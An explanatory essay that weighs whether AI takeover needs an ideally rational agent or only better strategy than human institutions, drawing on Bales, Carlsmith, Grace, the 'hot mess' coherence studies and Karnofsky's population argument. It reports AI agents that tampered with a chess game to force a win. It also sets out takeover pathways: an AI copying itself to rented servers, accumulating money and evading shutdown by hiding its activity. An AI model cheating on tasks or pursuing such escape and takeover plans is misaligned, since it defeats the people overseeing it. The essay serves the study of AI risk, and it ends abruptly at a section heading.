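# Does AI takeover require ideal agency, or only better strategy than human institutions?

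## What it means to treat takeover as a contest between imperfect players

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs, against human wishes, and humans acting together can no longer reverse it. Experts disagree about whether one could happen. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that, of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take an existential threat from AI seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

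Many arguments for worrying about AI takeover assume an ideally rational agent that never drops its one goal and makes no mistakes in its reasoning. Less attention goes to its opponents, which would be human institutions, meaning governments, firms, militaries and alliances. As decision-makers, these institutions change their minds, lose track of what their own departments know and take months to act. Does a takeover require an ideal agent, or only one that plays better than these institutions?

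### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control", which is wider and vaguer than "takeover". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found them too varied to yield a common one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions until they can no longer follow or correct them, from active loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight. Takeover is active loss of control that has gone so far that nobody can undo it.

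Humans could also lose control without a contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might gradually replace human labour and thinking across the economy, culture and the state, until voting and consumer choice have little influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption is sufficient to cause the loss. A low risk of takeover would therefore not reduce these other risks.

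What would the AI side have won? Bales defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so, and he begins with two meanings of "power". Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things oneself, and one party can gain it at no cost to anybody else: a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. From these he derives three ways for humans to lose power:

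- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. (A good basketball coach has power over the team, but with its consent, so the coach does not dominate it.)
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and company.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

One loss can occur without the others. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People there might live well and still have no say in nearly everything that happened. In a contest over control, domination and disenfranchisement matter most directly because they concern who decides. Incapacitation may or may not follow.

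A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination also requires more than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand later attacks as well as present ones. An AI system that wrecked both civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. A takeover does not strictly require such an advantage, since a side with a smaller lead can still try and may get lucky.

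### Ideal agency and the money pump

Ideal agency means acting as if maximising one fixed, consistent utility function over the long run, without errors of reasoning. The idea comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A utility function *u* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If a prospect *P* leads to outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, its value is

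*V*(*P*) = Σ *p*ᵢ · *u*(*x*ᵢ)

and the agent picks the prospect with the highest value. Suppose utility is simply money. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is then worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. Raise the chance of losing to two-thirds and the gamble is worth nothing.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the result behind this. An agent whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if it were doing this sum, whatever goes on inside it. It must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness). If it ranks P above Q and Q above R, it must rank P above R (transitivity). Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not change which side it prefers (independence). And no outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could offset it (continuity).

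In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson illustrates intransitive preferences with an academic weighing three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title outweighs a small cut in pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. No utility function can represent these preferences, because *u*(A) would have to exceed *u*(B), *u*(B) exceed *u*(C), and *u*(C) exceed *u*(A).

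The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, then B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. Each trade looks like an improvement to the academic, who ends up $60 poorer with the original contract. The dean can then start again. Philosophers call the victim of such a scheme a money pump.

The loss depends on the dean knowing the preferences, controlling all three contracts and making the offers in the order that works. An employer who posted the three contracts on a noticeboard would collect nothing. An academic who knew the whole sequence in advance would see that taking B leads to paying for A, and would avoid the loss by stopping at C. Gustafsson replies with cleverer schemes, including one in which looking ahead leads the agent to pay at the first step. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz also constructs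 a pump that foresight cannot stop, though it works only if the exploiter is persistent. He questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational.

In a contest, that philosophical question matters less than how exploitation works. A player with cyclic preferences loses something only when an opponent notices the cycle and acts on it. Gustafsson also rules out exploiters who know more than their victims, because losing to someone with better information need not be a sign of irrationality. That restriction is fair in a theory of rationality, but real opponents don't follow it. An AI system that understood a government's internal quarrels better than its ministers did could exploit them, and people could do the same to an AI system with muddled goals.

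Takeover arguments usually depend on more than an agent meeting the axioms. The axioms govern preferences at one moment, so an agent can want one thing this year and another the next without breaking them. They also don't restrict what an agent wants, so a system that cared only about the next five minutes could satisfy them all. A single goal that lasts for years and reaches across the world is a further assumption. Whether choices count as consistent also depends on how outcomes are described. Gustafsson points out that if outcomes can be described as finely as one likes, any series of choices is consistent, because "A, when I could have kept A for free" then counts as a different outcome from A.

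Coherence, a more practical notion, is the degree to which a system's choices over time and across situations serve the same goals. A state in which one ministry subsidises coal and another taxes it is less coherent than a state with a single energy policy. It wastes money even without a rival to exploit the inconsistency, but it may still be coherent enough to fight a war.

### Bounded rationality

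No physical agent reaches the ideal. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon began a research programme from this premise in 1955, when he proposed replacing the "economic man" of the textbooks with an account of choice that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as someone who knows all his options, foresees all their consequences and can do any calculation needed to find the best one. Simon later named his alternative bounded rationality, meaning decision-making under limits of memory, time, information and computing power.

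Most formal models assume that an ideal agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out a problem with this assumption: someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Guessing would then be sensible, even though it violates the theory. Other departures from the theory can also be beneficial. When an animal's current food options carry information about what will soon be available, choices that look intransitive can bring in the most food.

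AI systems run on finite hardware for a finite time, so the same limits apply to them as to a cabinet or a general staff. Faster chips relax those limits but don't remove them. Nobody has worked out perfect play even in chess, where both sides see the whole board and agree on the rules. An AI would almost certainly fall short of ideal rationality in world politics, so the more useful question is how far short it would fall, and at which tasks.

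### Motive and capability

Arguments about takeover often conflate whether an AI system would keep pursuing power after setbacks with whether it would win if it did. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), uses separate premises for AI being capable of disempowering humanity and for AI trying to do so. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, likewise separates capabilities from propensities and treats both as necessary for loss of control.

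Bales lists the claims behind the takeover argument, some of which concern motive and others capability. The claims about motive are that some AI systems will be goal-driven, that some of their goals will be broad, covering long periods and large scales, that humans will lack the control to keep those goals compatible with human flourishing, and that the goals will give the systems reason to seek power. This last idea is called instrumental convergence. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all want them. The claims about capability are that goal-driven systems will be much better than humans at a range of relevant tasks, that they will outnumber humans, and that humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.

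The capability claims do not include ideal rationality. If it belongs anywhere in the argument, it is in the account of motive, where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work Bales draws on, has set out the conditions in more detail. Even there, ideal rationality may be a stronger condition than necessary. *SysAdmin* cites an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to beat a chess engine. Some agents that were losing tampered with the game and disabled the opponent to force a win. Their goal was limited to one game, and they were not good enough at chess to win it fairly. Cheating at chess is much less serious than seizing a country, but the experiment suggests that a short-lived goal can be enough to make an agent break the rules.

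The two questions also affect each other, because an AI system with poor odds has less reason to try. Bales observes that even the victor in a war suffers losses, that humans would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and that peaceful trade might therefore serve a self-interested system better than force. A system sure of an easy win would not need to weigh these drawbacks, so even a weak desire for more power might be enough to make it try.

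Evidence on either question is still early. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps, not that the probability is low. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployment, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, well behind those of late 2026. Each property was also graded separately, so the grades don't show how a system that combined several of them would fare against a government trying to stop it.

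### Absolute and relative standards

An absolute standard of rationality measures how far a player is from perfect play, while a relative standard compares the player with its actual opponent. A chess master falls well short of perfection but still beats a novice almost every time, because the novice makes larger mistakes and the master can see them. The comparison can also change with the opponent. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by training adversarial programs to find their weaknesses, so a player that is far above human level in general may still have a weakness that a particular rival can exploit.

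A relative edge, then, is being better than the actual opponent at something that matters in the contest, however far from ideal. The usual candidates are these:

- Consistency: a player that holds to one policy gains on a rival that reverses course after every election.
- Speed: a player that acts within the hour may finish before a committee has met.
- Coordination: systems with different strengths may be able to pool them, or to make agreements with one another that people could not make with them.
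- Numbers: AI systems could come to outnumber people as they spread through phones, computers and cars, although Bales admits that it is unclear how to count them.
- Planning: a player may consider more steps ahead and more ways for a plan to fail.

A system may have some of these without the rest, so a fast system may plan badly. Some writers set a stricter relative standard, "efficiency relative to humans", which still does not require perfection.

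Human institutions and AI systems can fail in the same ways. Chin and colleagues argue that any player in control, whether a person or an organisation, must be able to set and revise its goals, to sense what is happening, decide and intervene in a working loop, to respond in enough different ways to the problems it meets, and to keep the aims of its parts in line with the whole. A government falls short when its statistics arrive late, its committees deadlock or its agencies work against each other, and a group of AI agents could fall short on the same points. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control to some degree. Their notion of control is much broader than the one at stake in a takeover, so the conclusion does not show that modest AI could take over, but it is a reason to take the weaknesses of human institutions into account.

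Relative standards matter most when the sides are not too far apart. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to take power over humans but still have reason to want human labour or fear human resistance. Weaker systems could not take power, and far stronger ones would have little reason to control people, though they might still do great harm by taking the resources people need. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists.

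There are three positions in this debate. The first is that takeover requires a coherent long-term agent, because only a system that keeps pursuing the same far-reaching goal would sustain a bid for power. The second is that an AI only needs to be better at strategy than human institutions, because those institutions are themselves slow, divided and inconsistent. The third is that this advantage would not be enough against humans who also have AI, because they could close the gap with tool AI, which does bounded tasks for people and pursues no long-term goal of its own.

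## The case that takeover needs a coherent long-term agent

A takeover would probably take a long time. An AI system would have to gather resources, hide or explain away its actions, overcome the people and other AI systems that tried to stop it, and then keep control. Most of the risks would come early and most of the rewards late. According to the first position, only a system that kept the same goal throughout would finish. A system that abandoned its goal halfway would have exposed itself without getting the rewards, and would have given humans a warning.

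Small lapses also add up. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of sticking to its plan at each decision, and any lapse ruins the plan. Its chance of completing a plan with 100 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 decisions, the chance is below 1%, so the system would probably fail even if human institutions never outwitted it. This calculation overstates the problem, since many lapses can be repaired. If the system caught and corrected nine in ten of them, its chance of completing the 500 decisions would rise to about 61%.

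### What a takeover plan demands of a system

Carlsmith sets out what an AI system would need in order to seek power as a means to some other goal. Imagine a system that looks after a company's computers. Its plan is to copy itself to rented machines, earn money there for a year, buy up suppliers that a government depends on, and only then make demands. The plan could fail for want of any of these:

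- Planning capability: the system must be able to search through possible plans, choose one by some criterion and carry it out. Without this ability, it might manage every step on request, from renting a machine to drafting a contract, but nobody would request those steps in that order.
- Planning-driven behaviour: plans must actually govern what the system does. A language model might write the whole scheme into a thriller for one user and then go back to correcting another user's spreadsheet.
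- Execution coherence: later behaviour must be consistent enough for the plan to go ahead. Otherwise the copies might spend the money on something else in the fourth month, or report the unexplained rental bill to the company.
- Consideration of the option: the search must include plans for gaining power, which takes some knowledge of the world and of the system's own position in it. A system that never thought of leaving the company's machines would stay there, even if leaving would have served its goals.
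- Concern for outcomes: the system must care at least a little about what happens in the world. If it cared only about following its instructions to the letter, it would have no use for the suppliers.
- A long enough time horizon: the system must care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to win power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but there may be no time to hack into it. Likewise, a system that cared only about this week's work would gain nothing from power that arrived next year.

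A system that met all six conditions might still have no good reason to try. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. She has to weigh how much she wants the money, given that she would spend it on the run (*A*), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (*I*), how bad it would be to fail (*F*), and how good her life is if she stays honest (*S*). If *p* is her chance of success, one simple way to write the condition for stealing is

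*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 8 and *S* is 2, in arbitrary units. At even odds the left side is −0.5, so she stays honest. She would need a chance of success above two in three to do otherwise. Incoherence can lower *p* by making an AI system likely to abandon its plans, and a system that knew this about itself would have less reason to start one.

Carlsmith requires only "adequate" coherence and an "adequate" time horizon, not ideal agency, and thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions. Companies want systems that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business, which takes planning, follow-through and attention to results. Whether AIs will have a long enough time horizon is harder to judge. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future, and many useful tasks are short. But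 someone may well want an AI to help a company grow over five years. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for instance if a system trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

### How goal-directed real systems are

The first position therefore also depends on the claim that real systems are likely to fall short of these conditions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) gives reasons to think they might. She questions the inference from "this system has goals" to "this system will try to control everything". The inference holds for many utility maximisers, because almost any resource could help them a little, but not for a system that merely tends to bring about some result in a range of circumstances.

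Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards goals without maximising utility. Every physical agent is one, including every human, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. She pictures a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A machine far along the spectrum would rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

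Much useful work might need only what Grace calls "weak pseudo-agents", which resemble maximisers less than humans do. One example is a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more coherent. Buyers might even prefer such machines if maximisers with slightly wrong goals do great damage, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

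The money-pump arguments, by contrast, suggest a pressure towards consistency, since an agent that notices its own inconsistencies has a reason to remove them. Grace doubts that this always leads to consistency. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. If the agent accepted swaps between fruits it valued equally, an exploiter could still lead it around the cycle, collecting two payments each round instead of three.

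Grace's most important point is that showing a pressure towards goal-directedness exists does not show that it is strong enough to make AI systems goal-directed enough for disaster. Disaster requires more goal-directedness than a rock has and perhaps less than a perfect maximiser has, but nobody has established how much it requires or how strong the pressures are.

That uncertainty doesn't favour the first position, because the bar could also be low. Grace herself says that humans may not be very far along the spectrum, yet seem enough like maximisers "to be alarming". Part of her case is also dated. In 2022 she described a possible future in which most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which produce text or pictures from an input without pursuing goals in the world. AI companies have since set out to build agents.

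### Whether more intelligent systems are more coherent

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. If this holds for AI, systems that are better at planning a takeover would also tend to be less likely to stick to the plan.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence; one of the rankers had also drawn up a list. None of them knew the hypothesis. "Intelligence" meant capability, regardless of how well the entity used it. For "coherence", the rankers had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's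 behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence. Comparisons between organisations and individuals are less reliable, because at least one ranker placed every organisation above every person for intelligence, reasoning that organisations consist of people. Sohl-Dickstein also considered the possibility that institutions' internal rules let many people pursue a goal more coherently than any of them could alone.

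The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. Discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about an oak tree, which looks coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe but would not pull a lever to get water even if it were thirsty and boxed in with one.

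The same commenter suspected a selection effect in the list of organisations. Organisations can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and those that are neither rarely become known. The two qualities would then seem opposed in a list of famous organisations even if they were unrelated in general. The survey is best read as a record of what 11 researchers thought in early 2023, and Sohl-Dickstein himself called it a pilot.

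### Systematic and random errors

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

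Incoherence = Variance / Error

A value of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, as a system with a fixed wrong goal might. A value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, the calculation uses unit tests, which are small automatic checks on whether code works. A test that fails in a fraction *f* of the runs contributes *f*² to the squared bias and *f*(1 − *f*) to the variance, and these contributions are averaged over the tests. Suppose three agents each attempt the same four-test task eight times.

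| Agent | Failures over eight runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One test fails every time, the others never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Each test fails twice | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| C | Each test fails once | 0.125 | 0.0156 | 0.1094 | 0.875 |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only A fails predictably. Agent C makes half as many errors as B but scores higher on incoherence, because the score depends on the mix of errors rather than their number.

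Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (from MMLU), 500 real software problems (from SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

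Their most robust result is that, across these tasks, when models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate. Telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence in most cases, but this effect was much weaker.

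Results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both systematic and random. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

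The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is a simple stand-in for pursuing a goal. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

This is the most direct evidence available for the first position. It suggests that an AI system that goes wrong during long, hard work may be more likely to blunder than to carry out a hidden plan. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for goals that training rewards by mistake. A capable system might pursue those quite consistently, so they recommend more research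 on badly specified goals.

### What the measurements leave open

Critics object that the ratio is not what most people mean by coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence", but a later version uses "error-incoherence" to make the narrower meaning clear.

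For a takeover plan, the number of errors matters more than the share of them that is random. On a single pass-or-fail test with failure rate *f*, the ratio is *f*(1 − *f*)/*f* = 1 − *f*, which is the pass rate. A system that randomly slipped at one decision in 10,000 would therefore score 0.9999, close to the maximum, yet it would complete a plan of 500 decisions about 95% of the time even if any slip ruined the plan. So a high ratio alone can't show that a system lacks follow-through. This arithmetic doesn't account for the result on length, though, because on a single test it would make harder tasks look less incoherent.

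It is also uncertain why longer attempts end in more varied answers. Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant, but some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. Longer attempts at those questions would produce more varied answers whatever model was answering, so the correlation, though real, would not show that long reasoning itself makes a model less consistent.

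A system that hid its goals might answer test questions just as its developers wanted and behave differently only when it had a real chance of gaining power. In principle, that behaviour would count as bias, because it would consistently lead to an outcome nobody intended. But a test would detect it only by creating the right opportunity, which multiple-choice science questions don't do. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. Their experiments also date from the summer of 2025, so the levels they measured may not hold for the models of late 2026.

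Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If an agent with Agent B's figures could average three attempts, its ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 and its error would halve. The researchers warn that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo an action and try again. But an AI system could still compare several versions of a plan before acting.

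### Capable systems that are still a mess

Several LessWrong commenters rejected the assumption that a messy system is safe. One argued that what matters is how much a system influences its surroundings. Humans are inconsistent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would be unlikely to exist unless somebody was trying to make them. Another rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument with amoebas reassuring themselves that humans are too incoherent to threaten them, while humans keep killing them with soap and bleach, usually without noticing.

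Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 40 that applies 60% of it has an effective capability of 24. A system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30, so it is more effective though half as coherent. Whether AI systems become more effective as they grow therefore depends on whether their capability rises faster than their coherence falls, which the survey did not measure.

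The amoeba argument works better for harm than for takeover. Someone who pours bleach down a drain does not need a plan, because the amoebas do not organise any resistance. In a takeover, people would try to recover control, and the AI side would have to stop them. Large enough accidents could be catastrophic without giving any AI system that kind of control.

Congress is a better comparison because it exercises lasting control. One commenter pointed out that it passes binding laws despite ranking low for coherence. Its members disagree, change their minds and lose their seats, but courts and agencies keep applying a law until someone repeals it. Much of the follow-through comes from records and procedures rather than a single, consistent set of goals. An AI system with shifting attention might get similar support from written plans, task lists and checks by other copies of itself.

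So the first position does establish a minimum. Some process on the AI side has to sustain a bid for power for as long as it takes, recover from enough of its lapses, and keep defending what it has won. The minimum would be lower for a plan that took a week than for one that took ten years, and lower against weak resistance than strong. But a system could meet it even if it had cyclic preferences about matters that don't affect the plan, had several goals that all benefit from power, and regularly made mistakes that it noticed in time. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that "human levels of coherence will do fine".

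## The case that being better than human institutions is enough

If human levels of coherence can keep a plan going, the outcome depends on who plans and acts better. Two separate arguments support the second position, that an advantage over human institutions is enough. The first is that AI could choose better strategies than any human institution can. The second is that AI systems no cleverer than people could come to outnumber them.

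### Efficiency relative to an opponent

The argument about skill uses a standard called efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the former AI alignment website Arbital, defines two kinds. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Both definitions apply within a domain, such as chess or share prices.

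An efficient agent can still be wrong. It may badly misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you can't know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could work that out, the agent could too, and it would correct the estimate. Stock markets come close to this standard. The price of a large company's shares often turns out to have been wrong, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict which shares will move by 10% in the next month.

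The difference from ideal rationality lies in which alternatives count. Let *S* be all the strategies open to an agent and *H* the smaller set that its human opponents can think of. Write *V*(*s*) for the expected value of a strategy by the agent's own preferences, and *a* for the strategy it chooses. Then

- Ideal choice: *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*
- Efficiency relative to humans: *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*s*) for every *s* in *H*

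Suppose the best possible plan for some goal has a 90% chance of success, and the best plan any human could find has a 40% chance. An AI system that chose a plan with a 45% chance would be only half as likely to succeed as it would be with the best possible plan, but it would still be efficient relative to humans, meaning that no human could suggest a better plan.

A system can win without meeting even this standard. An amateur should assume that a chess program's strange move is good, but a grandmaster with hours to think can't always assume so and may occasionally find a better one. Chess programs are therefore not efficient relative to all humans, but they still beat grandmasters. A commenter on the Arbital article similarly objected that nothing important about AI safety changes when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, so efficiency is enough for many interesting consequences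 and necessary for almost none. Someone who replied conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

### Why large companies have not taken over

Large companies can do things that no individual could, but Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that this ability is confined to work that many people can do at the same time. Their record therefore may not show what superhuman ability in general leads to. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can each work on a part. In a Go match in 2010, by contrast, a company the size of Microsoft could have found the best player on its staff, but it would not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion.

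The best-known test of pooled strategy is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts that more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated them, a fifth master advised, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

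This result supports both sides. Pooling helped the World Team play far above the level of its strongest members, but its thousands of players still lost to one person. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online forum during the game, and added a footnote saying that this substantially weakened the evidence. Because Kasparov could see the team's plans, the game was not a fair test of what teams can do.

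Arbital claims that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, so companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would. When a company sacks its chief executive or drops a bad policy, its share price often jumps. Many investors had known about the mistake for years, but they could not make money by correcting it, so it continued. This is a plausible pattern, not a measurement, and judging the quality of institutional decisions requires better evidence than a few share prices. But it does show why an enormous company can still be inefficient, even relative to its own shareholders.

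### Speed and copying

The people in a company also can't reason faster together than they can individually when each step depends on the last. Ten thousand engineers can work on ten thousand parts at once, but nobody can take the second step of an argument before somebody has taken the first. Yudkowsky calls the number of steps taken in sequence "serial causal depth". A human neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so one second of human thought can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. One remark involves much more thought than one processor step, so the comparison shows only how much room there is for faster thinking.

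Thinking faster would do little for astronomers who are waiting for a telescope. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that thinking limits their researchers more than equipment does. Yudkowsky did not expect faster hardware to be a main driver of AI self-improvement. His question of when an AI system's actions will outpace people's reactions is more useful for understanding a contest between AI and people. He estimates that powerful governments take weeks or months to react, and that individuals, who can do less, take minutes or seconds.

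Yudkowsky also argued that human science gains surprisingly little from extra people. There were vastly more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, but in his judgement the world did not change more, though he admitted to having only a distant grasp of most fields. If the reason is that discoveries have to come one after another, a million AI researchers would face the same limit. But the reason may be that people take decades to train, can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, and lose good ideas in bureaucracies. AI systems could avoid much of that, because a developer can copy a trained system with all its skills. Yudkowsky thought these human limits explained more than the need to make discoveries in sequence.

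A million copies of a good AI strategist might not produce a much better strategy than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that two factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and making it a second time is worth almost nothing. Identical AI systems seem especially likely to have the same ideas. Copying would still help with work that divides easily, such as searching millions of computers for security flaws.

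### Karnofsky's population argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bases his case on the number of AI systems rather than on better strategy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AI systems are roughly as capable as people and asks how many there could be.

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

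10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies could pay for more hardware, their number would grow.

The argument has five premises:

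- Skill: an AI system can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
- Cheap copies: running the system costs so little compared with training it that its developer can run a vast number at once.
- Growth: the copies can earn money to rent more computers, and can find ways to run on fewer of them.
- Survival: some of them find a place where people can't switch them off. They might recruit human allies to rent servers, or make it look as though they were still working for the company that runs them.
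- Coordination: the copies work together against humans, and so do the AI systems that people are relying on for help.

The case depends most on its last premise, and Karnofsky does not argue for it. He stipulates that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AI systems that team up to overthrow humanity, and then asks what would happen. He also relies on this premise to answer the common objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems might hold one another in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, but that is true only if the AIs are all on the same side. He says little about how they would reach an agreement, beyond suggesting that they could email each other.

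The argument also assumes more skill than "human-level" suggests. In Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that one could make the whole case for extreme concern even if AI were never smarter than a human. But he described systems as capable as the most capable humans. A million copies of one of the world's best hackers would be a much greater threat than a million average office workers.

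### How many copies could run now

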